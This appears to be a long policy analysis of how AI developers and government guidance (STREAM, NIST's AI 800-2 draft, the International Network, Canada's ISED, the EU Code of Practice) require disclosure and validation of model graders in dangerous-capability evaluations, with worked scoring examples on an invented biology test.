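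For full credit, the developer must also disclose changes to the grader, such as fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that gives the model extra instructions or tools). In the paper's sample text, a fictional developer says it fine-tuned its grader on 2,847 expert-graded microbiology question-and-answer pairs, none of them from the current test, and gave it access to a database of laboratory protocols. A reader can infer that the grader is probably strict or lenient in the same ways as those experts, and that the database may help it recognise correct steps missing from the reference answer.

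McCaslin and colleagues want developers to identify the grader model partly because of self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own outputs. Readers can look for this bias only if they know which model did the grading. STREAM does not require developers to say whether the grader and the tested model belong to the same family, so readers have to notice that themselves.

Under the process criterion, a developer earns half a point for paraphrasing the grader's instructions and can earn the full point by printing an example prompt, with sensitive parts blacked out. Gupta and colleagues found that a single sentence in the prompt can shift the grades. A developer summarising its instructions would have little reason to mention such a sentence, so readers would probably see it only in the full prompt.

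The rule that "all or most" of the further details are enough creates a loophole in the process criterion. If the grader scored each answer several times, this criterion has three further details: the example prompt, the fact of repeated scoring, and the method of combining the scores. A developer could omit the prompt, supply the other two, and claim to have provided most of the details. A strict scorer might object that the prompt contains most of the information, and the scoring rules don't resolve this disagreement.

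STREAM gives a developer as much credit for validating an automated grader against another model grader as for validating it against human experts. A developer that used experts must state how many there were and how they were qualified, but one that used a second model doesn't have to name it. Two graders from the same model family could make the same mistakes and agree closely, and the developer would still earn full credit for reporting their agreement.

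### The rubric, and how the rules differ for human graders

A grader can agree perfectly with experts and still give wrong grades if they all follow a faulty rubric. McCaslin and colleagues mention rubrics that lower scores by rejecting correct answers given in different units, and lenient rubrics that let a model earn credit by guessing. A separate criterion, 2(iii), covers where the rubric came from and applies to both human and model grading.

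A developer that uses an unchanged public benchmark must at least name the benchmark and its designers' institution. If the developer wrote the test or changed the grading, it must also give the qualifications and affiliation of the people responsible. For full credit, it must state whether anyone checked the rubric, describe the check, and, where relevant, explain what happened to questions with ambiguous answers. In the sample text, two microbiologists with doctorates write the rubric, two others check it independently, and the developer discards the five questions on which they disagree.

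In the same sample text, the developer's staff kept refining the rubric as they read the grader's output. This is good practice, but if experts later validate the grader on the answers used for refinement, agreement will probably look better than it would on new answers. No criterion specifically covers whether the developer used separate answers for refinement and validation.

STREAM has similar criteria for human graders. The developer should report the graders' qualifications and affiliation, how many there were, and how it recruited them. It should describe their instructions and report how well they agreed, ideally with a statistic. Full credit also requires stating how many people graded each answer and how they settled disagreements.

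The rules for human graders are in some respects stricter than those for model graders. A developer must state whether its human graders were blinded, for example to whether a person or a model had written an answer. It doesn't have to do so for model graders, although labels can affect their scores too. A published prompt would at least show whether the grader was told which model had written the answer. The developer must also flag disagreements among human graders if they could affect the conclusion about risk. For a model grader, it can report only a single agreement figure, even if the disagreements were concentrated in the most dangerous questions.

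STREAM's requirements for human and model graders differ most when a check is missing. If no statistic suits a human-graded test, perhaps because it has too few questions, the developer has to describe the graders' disagreements in words. With a model grader, the developer can report that there was no comparison and explain why. Yet human graders with doctorates in the subject would seem to need less checking than a language model.

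### Why the details must be in the model report itself

Scorers count only what is in the model report. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear in a benchmark's original paper but not in the developer's model report. They want readers to have all the evidence in one place, so that important information does not get lost between documents.

Under this rule, a developer that uses a public benchmark with its own grader prompt can't just link to the prompt. The developer has to describe the grading and reproduce an example of the prompt in its report. Developers often adapt benchmarks, so a reader who follows a link can't tell whether the developer used the prompt as published. A description in the report commits the developer to an account of what it did.

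Developers can state some information, such as the threat model or the safeguards in place, once for all tests, but the grader criteria don't include this allowance. The template also puts the grader in the part that developers fill in separately for each test, so a scorer could refuse credit if a report only says in its introduction that GPT-5 graded everything. Developers with many model-graded tests would have to repeat themselves, but this takes little effort and avoids confusion where the graders differ.

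The single-document rule also excludes reports by outside testers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, has independently published a report on GPT-5.5. Grader details in such a report are useful to readers but do not raise the developer's score. When a developer hires outside testers, McCaslin and colleagues suggest letting them fill in the parts of the form they know best, such as how they built the test. The exception to the rule lets a developer withhold sensitive details if a third party publicly confirms having seen them.

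### Scoring a two-sentence description

The invented biology test from above, with its 1,920 answers, can show how the criteria work together. Suppose the developer describes its grader like this:

> GPT-5 graded each answer against a reference protocol and passed it if every step was present and correct. We compared its grades with those of human experts and found strong agreement.

On identity, the description earns 0.5. It names the base model but leaves open whether the developer fine-tuned it or gave it tools.

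The score for the process criterion is also 0.5. The first sentence describes both the rubric (every step must be present and correct) and the method of judging (comparison with a reference protocol). There is no example prompt, and no information on whether GPT-5 graded each answer once or several times. A harsher scorer could argue that the sentence describes the rubric but not the instructions, and give 0, so the scoring is still somewhat subjective.

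Validation scores 0 because the developer says that it compared the grader with humans but not how many there were or what they were experts in, and the minimum requires both. The phrase "strong agreement" earns no credit, and replacing it with a kappa of 0.72 on a random 192 answers wouldn't raise the score, because those details count only towards full credit and the minimum would still be incomplete.

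The developer could raise its score most easily by deleting the second sentence and writing that it did not validate the grader because no qualified experts were available in time. That would fully satisfy the validation criterion.

To earn all three points with the validation included, it could write:

> GPT-5, without fine-tuning, tools or other modifications, graded each answer against a reference protocol. Its prompt read: "Compare the answer with the reference protocol. Pass the answer only if it contains every step of the reference, correctly and in similar detail. Accept different wording. Give your reasons in one sentence and finish with PASS or FAIL." We had it grade each answer five times and kept the majority verdict. Three microbiologists with doctorates independently graded a random sample of 192 of the 1,920 answers. Cohen's kappa between their majority verdict and GPT-5's was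 0.72.

| Version | Identity | Process | Validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two sentences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Original, with kappa and sample size added | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Original, with the validation replaced by a reason for not validating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Full rewrite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The rewrite has fewer than a hundred words, and a developer that had done the work would already have all the information. This supports STREAM's claim that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet. To also earn credit for the rubric, the developer would need another sentence or two on who wrote the reference protocols and who checked them.

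### Full credit for an unvalidated grader

It seems perverse that the developer in the example can gain a point by withdrawing its validation. The minimum is reasonable, because agreement with "human experts" means little if readers can't tell how many there were or whether they were qualified. The odd result comes from how generously STREAM treats developers that did no validation.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that meeting it would not take much more effort than running a rigorous evaluation. They wanted developers to describe what they had done. Expert grading of long biology answers is slow and expensive, so a criterion that could be met only by validating the grader would in effect have required developers to run new experiments. Rewarding candour also has some merit. Readers who learn that nobody checked the grader know to treat the score with caution, and if developers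 lost points for admitting this, they would have a reason to stay vague.

STREAM has a stricter rule for missing human baselines than for unvalidated graders. A developer that has no human scores for comparison must explain why, and STREAM expects most valid reasons to be that a comparison was infeasible or would have been uninformative. For full credit, the developer must support the explanation, for instance with the sources it consulted or a rough cost estimate. Another criterion then requires a substitute, such as earlier models' scores or thresholds set by an expert panel. For an unvalidated grader, any brief explanation is enough and no substitute is required, so "We ran out of time" would earn the full point. A rule modelled on the one for baselines might require the estimated cost of a proper validation and a smaller check in its place, such as 30 answers graded by one expert.

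STREAM also aims to avoid superficial compliance. It drops items of doubtful value to readers and replaces vague questions with specific ones. For example, a developer must state the question writers' experience in the field as well as describe how it built the test. The process criterion shows the benefit, because a printed prompt is hard to fake and easy to criticise. The explanation for not validating is more open-ended, and a developer could paste the same sentence into every report.

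### What a full-credit description leaves out

The criterion lets developers choose an agreement statistic and gives Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Spearman's rank correlation as examples. The paper's sample text uses Spearman's, which does not detect a grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The rewritten passage above uses kappa, which is only somewhat better because it does not show whether the grader's errors are too lenient or too harsh.

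One more sentence would remove the ambiguity: "The experts passed 38 of the 192 answers, the grader passed 49, and both passed 34." Readers could then work out all four validation counts and correct the reported score. The developer must have had these numbers to calculate kappa, so the authors' concern about workload doesn't explain why the criterion leaves them out. They may have followed the habit, common in many fields, of summarising agreement in one figure. The developer also doesn't have to report how well the validating experts agreed with each other, because the criterion on agreement between human graders applies only where humans produced the reported score.

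STREAM does better on the other choices that shape an automated score. Its criteria explicitly cover six of the eight described earlier and part of a seventh, the handling of refusals. If refusals affected a test, the developer should disclose their extent, for example by giving the number of questions the model declined, but it doesn't specifically have to say whether those questions were scored zero or excluded. No criterion mentions grader output that the software cannot read. At most, the general duty to flag surprising scoring details would apply.

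That requirement and several others hold only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored one. If a report doesn't mention failed gradings, there may have been none, or the developer may have excluded, say, 60 answers without saying so. The report would get the same score in both cases. Requiring developers to state the number of ungraded answers, even when it is zero, would let readers tell which case applies.

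STREAM deliberately scores how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a developer gets the same point for reporting a kappa of 0.2 as for reporting 0.9. STREAM warns against using its scores to judge whether a model is safe, and aims to give outsiders enough information to judge that for themselves. This approach is sensible because there is no agreed threshold for when a biology grader is good enough, and making scorers choose one would bring back the subjectivity that STREAM was meant to reduce.

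Disclosure might still improve the tests indirectly, because a developer that expects to publish a kappa of 0.2 has a good reason to fix the grader first. But STREAM also lets the developer skip the comparison for its next model without losing points, if it explains that experts were too expensive.

### Later versions and other risks

McCaslin and colleagues called version 1 a starting point and expected to revise it as the science of evaluation matured. No second version appears to have followed. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues described version 1 as the latest available and recommended future work on reporting in other risk domains and for other kinds of evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, cites the chemical and biological standard from August 2025. On its STREAM page, GovAI describes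 only that standard and says it focuses "initially" on chemical and biological risks.

There is also no sign of an official extension to cyberattacks, harmful requests or alignment, which developers test with model graders too. A reader could still apply the three grader criteria to those tests almost unchanged, because only the criteria's sample texts are specific to chemistry or biology.

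## What US and international government testing guidance asks

STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, but governments have written guidance on automated testing in general. The United States released a draft in January 2026. Nine countries and the European Union followed in July with *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both documents are voluntary and deal mostly with how to run a test, so testers can follow much of the advice without publishing anything about the grader.

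### The US draft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote the draft NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models with American AI organisations. According to NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including companies that build or deploy the systems and outside testers.

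Under the first two of the draft's three parts, evaluators should set objectives, choose benchmarks, design a protocol, run the test and look for bugs. The second part treats scoring as a group of settings that evaluators choose and document, including how many times the tested model attempts each question. The Network covers model graders under the same heading and refers readers to the US draft for more detail.

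The third part covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses several provisions in this part. Under Practice 3.2, evaluators should consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and the draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims.

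Individual results and transcripts could be more useful to a sceptical reader than a description of the grader. An outsider who had the 1,920 answers and grades from the invented biology test could ask other experts to regrade a random 192, then estimate the grader's error rates without the developer's help. But developers can hardly release answers that explain how to make a weapon, so this works best for tests with harmless content.

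In Practice 3.1, on statistical uncertainty, the draft identifies two sources of variation in a score: chance in the tested model's output and the choice of test questions. An interval based only on these leaves out the grader's mistakes, the problem Lee and colleagues demonstrated in simulations. The draft does warn that an analysis may not account for every influence on a score, such as prompt format and task conditions.

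The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. In July, the Network was still linking to the first draft. CAISI said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments, and it does not seem to have replied to them publicly. Commenters will therefore have to compare any final text with the draft to see whether CAISI took up their points. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments by 6 October on a separate evaluation framework, AI 200-2.

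### Comments on grading and reporting

Researchers at Princeton University argued that CAISI should treat reliability as a goal of testing alongside capability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and measured, among other things, how well the models could predict their own failures. They found that grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, distorted this measurement. If a model solves a task and is confident in its answer, but the answer key is wrong, the model looks overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified grading, the models' ability to predict their own failures improved in almost every case.

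They believe such errors distort reliability measures more than accuracy measures. For example, a model might solve 90 of 100 tasks and state 95 percent confidence in each. If the answer key is wrong for ten of the solved tasks, measured accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent, but the gap between stated confidence and measured accuracy triples from 5 to 15 points. The researchers asked CAISI to warn about this in its debugging advice.

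They also supported releasing transcripts and gave an example of their use. A model grader read the full transcript of each customer service task, checked it against a list of constraints, quoted the evidence for any violation and rated its severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which nobody could have learned from the accuracy scores. This is a good argument for releasing transcripts, but the comment gives no figure for how often the grader's findings were correct.

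Eighteen civil society groups sent the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when recommending houses, and had used a judge model to score the results automatically. It said the risk that a provider withdraws the judge model is a significant operational problem, because withdrawal would break the whole evaluation. The groups therefore want evaluators in areas such as housing, lending and health care to write down in advance how they would replace the judge model.

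Staff at the Alliance also audited the raw data by hand and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. Comparing only final grades with human grades might not have revealed a faulty template, because a grader can grade an answer accurately even if the tested model received the wrong question. The groups recommended combining automated benchmarks with human review, red teaming and field tests. The letter mostly concerns discrimination and does not ask CAISI to make evaluators publish details of the judge.

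The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that insurers and certifiers increasingly rely on evaluation results, and asked CAISI to take account of readers without technical training.

### The International Network's advice on model graders

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It wrote its document for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, including evaluators who work for businesses and governments.

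The Network recommends that evaluators decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because the decision can influence what they measure. A team that wants to know whether a model gives good advice may end up testing whether it mentions certain facts, because that is easier to score automatically. The Network also recommends weighing model graders, whose verdicts can vary between runs, against rule-based ones.

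The Network says evaluators who use a model grader should validate it against human judgements on a representative sample, and describes this as one of the most important procedural differences between automated and human grading. It doesn't specify a sample size, a minimum level of agreement or any required expertise for the human graders. An evaluator could meet the recommendation by having one colleague grade 20 answers, but a model grader that matched the colleague's grades on all 20 could still be wrong on more than a tenth of answers.

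The Network's other suggestions are weaker. Evaluators "may also consider" using several judges or rubrics, measuring how well the judges agree, and applying prediction-powered inference, the correction based on a human-graded subset. They should check the grader's bias and calibration, but the document does not explain how. Calibration presumably means that the grader's scores are at the same level as a human's. Checking this would catch the graders in Lyu and Thompson's study that ranked answers sensibly but accepted far too many or too few.

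Evaluators comparing models can adapt the prompts and settings to each one, because a prompt that suits one model may understate another's abilities. The scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always stay the same. Keeping them the same prevents a common kind of misleading comparison, but a grader can still score models from its own family more leniently. Evaluators would therefore have to validate the grader on each model's answers, which the Network does not specifically recommend.

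The Network also partly closes a gap in STREAM, which lets developers validate a grader on the same answers they used to refine its rubric. The Network says evaluators should adjust the protocol, including prompts and scoring, on different questions from those they use for the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the reported score, though it notes that large tests can use a smaller share for tuning. Reporting on fewer questions makes the score less precise. For a test with 200 questions and a true score of 20 percent, reporting on only 50 of them would double the margin of error from about 5.5 percentage points to 11.

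Evaluators should also keep separate logs of the tested model doing the tasks and the judge assessing its output, together with the prompt templates and scoring settings. If a judge marked each of the 1,920 biology answers five times, its log would have 9,600 entries. Anyone with access to that log could count the failed gradings, check how often the five verdicts differed, and see whether the prompt contained a sentence about consequences like those Gupta and colleagues tested.

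The Network does not, however, tell evaluators to publish judge logs or show them to anyone. Its explicit instructions on reporting cover the evaluation's purpose, the tested model's reasoning effort, statistical uncertainty, and signs that the model knew it was being tested. Its instruction to document changes to the protocol comes closest to asking for disclosure of the grading. The Network says these records let others judge whether the test was fair but does not say who should receive them.

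The scope is also narrower than that of a typical model report. The Network leaves out refusal testing, tests of how a model tends to behave, and assessments that need experts to judge professional-level work. Developers often use model graders in these areas. It also leaves out agent tests, although it considers many of its practices relevant to them. The document does not cover how to interpret results, such as a score of 26 percent when the threshold is 25 percent and the grader makes errors.

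### Graders that read transcripts

For reviewing logs, the Network refers evaluators to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 20 researchers from AISI, CAISI and other organisations. The paper describes how to search transcripts with "scanners". A scanner can be a simple keyword search or a language model with a rubric, and the second kind is a model grader. AISI researchers wrote most of the paper and one author is from CAISI, so it is better read as research advice than as official policy of either government.

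Scanners can change how a score is interpreted even if the original grading was exact. In the paper's example, each model attempted Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, ten times. Under the rule-based grading, a model passed a challenge if it submitted the correct hidden text. The scores were unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read some transcripts, they found that models had declined steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. The grading program had correctly marked these attempts as failures, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

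A keyword search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so Dubois and colleagues built a model-based scanner with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. During trials, the scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript, until they clarified the prompt. They warn that scanners may report content that isn't in the transcript, and recommend requiring scanners to cite the relevant passage.

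Their advice on replacing a grader is stricter than the Network's. Models respond differently to the same rubric and prompt, so evaluators have to revalidate the whole set-up whenever they change the scanner's model. If a provider withdrew a judge, as the National Fair Housing Alliance feared, the old agreement figures would no longer apply. Scores from before and after the change would be comparable only if the new judge regraded the old answers, which evaluators could arrange if they had kept their logs.

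For validation, at least two people should label subjective features such as tone or harmfulness, ideally without seeing the scanner's output or knowing what result the researchers expect. Evaluators can then calculate agreement statistics, or use a regression like the one in *Skewed Score* to look for bias. For objective features, the recommended measures include the confusion matrix, a table of the four counts a reader needs to correct a score.

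The Network recommends that humans check a representative sample of answers, while Dubois and colleagues recommend a stratified sample, which includes cases from every category of the scanner's output and extra borderline cases. Stratifying makes sense when a behaviour is rare, but it makes error rates calculated directly from the sample misleading.

Suppose a scanner reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 50 as refusals. Humans check 40 of the flagged transcripts and 40 of the others. They confirm 30 of the flagged ones and find two refusals that the scanner missed.

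| | In the checked sample | Scaled up to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and a refusal | 30 | 37.5 |
| Flagged, but not a refusal | 10 | 12.5 |
| Not flagged, but a refusal | 2 | 47.5 |
| Not flagged, and not a refusal | 38 | 902.5 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 44% |
| Specificity | 79% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The humans checked only 40 of the 950 unflagged transcripts and found two refusals the scanner had missed, so each stands for about 24. Scaled up, the scanner misses more than half of all refusals, and the estimated true refusal rate is 8.5 percent instead of the 5 percent it reports. Without this scaling, the scanner seems to catch nearly all refusals. The estimate is still rough because it rests on two cases, and the number of missed refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 157.

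A representative sample of 80 would not need scaling, but it would contain only about seven refusals, too few to estimate sensitivity well. Either method is defensible if the evaluator explains it. A reader who sees only "kappa 0.70 on 80 transcripts" cannot tell whether the evaluator adjusted the figure for the sampling. Neither STREAM nor the Network requires evaluators to describe how they selected cases in enough detail for the reader to work this out.

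### Canada's advice on what to publish

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* deals directly with disclosure. ISED is Canada's department for innovation and industry and houses the country's AI safety institute. The post is part of a series by members of the Network and is addressed to developers, outside testers, government bodies and independent researchers. It is worded as a proposal and includes no means of enforcement.

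If an evaluator uses a second model as a judge, ISED wants the report to state the judge's version and prompt, why the evaluator chose this method, and how far humans audited the automated scores. ISED gives the example of a judge that counts refusals and makes systematic mistakes in one direction. Human reviewers can catch such mistakes by spot-checking, and a reader who knows how much they checked can better assess the remaining uncertainty.

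ISED's advice on the grader's identity and prompt is stricter than STREAM's. The previous section's full-credit description of an invented biology test names "GPT-5" and prints its prompt, but it would fall short of ISED's advice because it does not give a version.

ISED asks for less information about validation than STREAM does. An evaluator could meet its request for the manner and extent of auditing by writing "Two staff members reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts", which omits whether the staff were experts and whether they agreed with the judge. STREAM asks for both, though it asks for agreement only at full credit. ISED may have assumed that evaluators would report an audit's outcome anyway, but an evaluator with an embarrassing result could follow the wording and omit it.

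ISED also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 89 percent. ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, so the interval does not account for grader error. If the 83 percent came from a model grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the corrected score would be about 91 percent, which is outside the interval. The information about human auditing could alert a reader to this problem, but the reader would need figures from the audit to correct the score.

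ISED also says evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer of the tested model. This covers an evaluator's financial or institutional interests, but not the choice of grader. A tester with no ties to OpenAI could therefore use one OpenAI model to grade another without pointing out that the same company made both, and STREAM does not address this case either.

ISED accepts that evaluators must withhold some details, and suggests giving more to trusted bodies such as government institutes than to the public. For tests of misuse, it would have evaluators withhold any part of the metrics or protocol that could help an attacker, which might include parts of a grader's prompt. It also refers readers to a report template from CAISI, but cautions that rigid formats can encourage evaluators to game them.

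### Grader details that stay unpublished

The table compares the Network's document with ISED's post, leaving aside the US draft, which may still change.

| Grader detail | The Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Version and prompt | Keep in the records | Publish |
| Changes to the rubric during development | Document | No specific request |
| Comparison with humans | Carry out on a representative sample | Publish how and how far humans checked the scores |
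| Agreement statistic | Consider calculating | No specific request |
| Bias and calibration | Check | No specific request |
| Individual verdicts | Keep in the judge logs | No specific request |
| Number of answers without a valid grade | No specific request | No specific request |

Neither document asks evaluators to publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity or the counts behind them. Nor does either ask for the number and qualifications of the people who checked the grader, any fine-tuning or tools, or how many times it graded each answer. Some of this might come out anyway, because ISED wants evaluators to make clear the equation or code that produces a score. The code would show how the software combines several grades and what it does with an unreadable verdict, but not how many verdicts were unreadable.

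## What the EU Code of Practice makes developers document

Unlike the voluntary government guidance described above, the European Union's AI Act is law. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to keep records of how they tested their models. A developer can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

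The Code requires developers of the most advanced models to describe how they scored their evaluations, though it doesn't mention model graders. It also sets standards of rigour that would be hard to meet with a carelessly checked grader. Most of the documents go to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, rather than to the public.

### The Act, the Code and the companies that signed

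The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current wording of the AI Act's documentation rule, which covers every general-purpose model apart from some open-source ones. Developers must write technical documentation on the model's training and testing and on "the results of its evaluation", and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents.

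Article 55 of the Act places further duties on developers of models with systemic risk, which roughly means a danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations). Developers must evaluate such models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must document their adversarial testing (*Article 55*, in the online copy of the Act kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute).

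The second section of Annex XI applies only to these models and calls for a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including the evaluation criteria, the metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. Of the Act's documentation duties, this one comes closest to covering automated grading. A rubric is a set of evaluation criteria, so the developer has to describe it, but the annex doesn't require the developer to say whether a person or a model applied it.

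The Code turns these duties into concrete commitments. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, but the Act still applies to it.

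### Two documents with similar names

Two of the Code's three chapters each introduce a document about the model. The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, and the Safety and Security chapter requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which the Code shortens to "Model Report". The Model Report is for the AI Office and is separate from the model report or system card that a developer publishes at release, although a developer could use one text for both.

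| | Model Documentation Form | Safety and Security Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones | Models with systemic risk |
| Main recipient | The AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model get some fields | The AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Evaluation results | No field | All results relevant to systemic risk |
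| Scoring method | No field | A description |
| Inputs and outputs | No field | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has no space for test results, which is surprising because Article 53 names them explicitly. Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) commits developers to documenting at least everything in the Form. The Form has fields for the energy used in training, to two significant figures, and for the model's architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words, but a developer of a smaller model could complete every field without reporting any evaluations.

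Two fields relate indirectly to automated grading. One covers how the developer obtained its training, testing and validation data, including how it annotated them. The developer would have to mention a language model that wrote the reference answers for a test, but not one that only graded answers afterwards, because grading does not annotate the test data. The other field covers additional material that the developer makes available, such as evaluation code. That code might contain the grader's prompt, but a developer that has released no code would have none to list.

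The gap probably exists because the drafters based the Form on the first section of Annex XI and left the second section, which covers evaluation strategies and results, to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. That measure applies only to models with systemic risk. For other models, the AI Office would have to use Measure 1.2 to request any additional information it needs for its work. Few people worry about bioweapons tests on small models, so the gap matters less for safety than it might seem.

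### What the AI Office learns about scoring

Experts appointed by the Commission drafted the rules in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. According to their accompanying statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules.

Measure 7.3 contains the main provisions on evaluations. The fifth item of its first point calls for all results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. With the results, the developer must describe how it ran the evaluations, which tests and tasks it used, how it scored them, how it got the best performance out of the model, and how the scores compare with human baselines and with other model versions and evaluation settings.

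For the invented biology test with 1,920 answers, a developer might write, "We graded the answers automatically against reference protocols." This describes how the developer scored the test, and no provision lists further details the developer must include. STREAM, by contrast, has separate criteria for the grader's identity, process and validation.

There is a good argument that one sentence is not enough. The same point of Measure 7.3 covers results and "any information relevant to understanding them", and the eight items are a minimum. In the earlier example, the grader's errors raised the test's score from 20 to 26 percent, just over the danger threshold. The AI Office could not understand that result without knowing the error rates. The signatories have also agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A developer could reply that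 the chapter also makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk. That reply is weak if a model's biology score is close to the threshold, but much stronger if the model scores 2 percent.

The sixth item requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. It is not specified whether the samples must include the grades. Even with the grades, five answers are too few to estimate a grader's accuracy well. A grader that misgrades 10 percent of answers has a 59 percent chance of grading five random answers correctly. If experts at the AI Office found all five grades correct, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the grader's error rate would still be 45 percent.

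The AI Office can also ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. This may be the most useful provision in the chapter for checking a grader, because the AI Office could have its own experts grade a few hundred answers and calculate the grader's error rates without relying on any validation by the developer. But the AI Office has to request the samples and find qualified microbiologists to grade them.

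Measure 7.1 also covers grading indirectly, because it requires a developer to describe how the model has been used, including to evaluate other models. If OpenAI graded a new model's answers with GPT-5, this use would belong in the Model Report on GPT-5. The report on the new model would need to mention it only as part of the scoring method. An official trying to find out which model graded a test might therefore have to search the developer's reports on older models, and would find nothing there if the grader came from another company.

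Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A developer can normally keep its grader's prompt from the public, but it could not redact the prompt from this report on commercial grounds. It could still omit the prompt, since no measure specifically requires developers to include it.

The AI Office may not have any of this documentation when the model comes out. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late and send an interim version first. The interim version has to contain the reasons for releasing the model and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but not the evaluation documentation from Measure 7.3. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office reads how the developer scored its tests.

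Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep certain records for at least ten years after release and hand them over on request. These records include a detailed description of the evaluations, with their results and "strategies". The Code does not define "strategies", but Annex XI does, and includes criteria and metrics in the definition. The AI Office could therefore reasonably demand the full rubric under this measure, even if the Model Report only summarises it.

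### Appendix 3 and the model grader

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires the evaluations that developers carry out before release to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines all three and gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate them. The right-hand column of the table is inference, because the examples don't cover model graders.

| Standard | Definition in the Code | Implication for a model grader |
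|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them | The developer should measure the grader's errors, and correct the score or choose a better grader if they are large |
| External validity | Results are a suitable proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test | A passing grade should correspond to an answer that would work in practice |
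| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them | The developer should record the grader's version, prompt and settings, and the rule for combining grades |

Internal validity has the clearest consequences for automated grading. One of the glossary's examples is avoiding labelling bias, "particularly" with human annotators, through blinding or by reporting how well the annotators agree. The word "particularly" implies that the concern also applies without human annotators, most obviously to model graders. For a model grader, the equivalent of agreement between annotators is agreement with human experts. Blinding works less well for model graders because it removes little of their self-preference.

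Another example is running an evaluation several times while changing individual parts of it. The Code mentions changing prompts and safeguards, but a developer could also change the grader. If a grader from another company scored the model at 20 percent on the biology test instead of 26, the developer would know that its conclusion depended on the grader. Using a second grader costs much less than expert grading, though both graders can make the same mistakes.

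Taken literally, "as accurate as scientifically possible" is a strict standard. The correction for sensitivity and specificity requires only a few hundred expert grades, so a developer that reports an uncorrected 26 percent has not been as accurate as it could be. But the AI Office would have trouble enforcing that reading, because the glossary lists examples that "may" show validity and accepts that the evidence will differ between risks and methods. A developer could cite a large test, good statistics and careful inspection of transcripts without ever comparing its grader with an expert.

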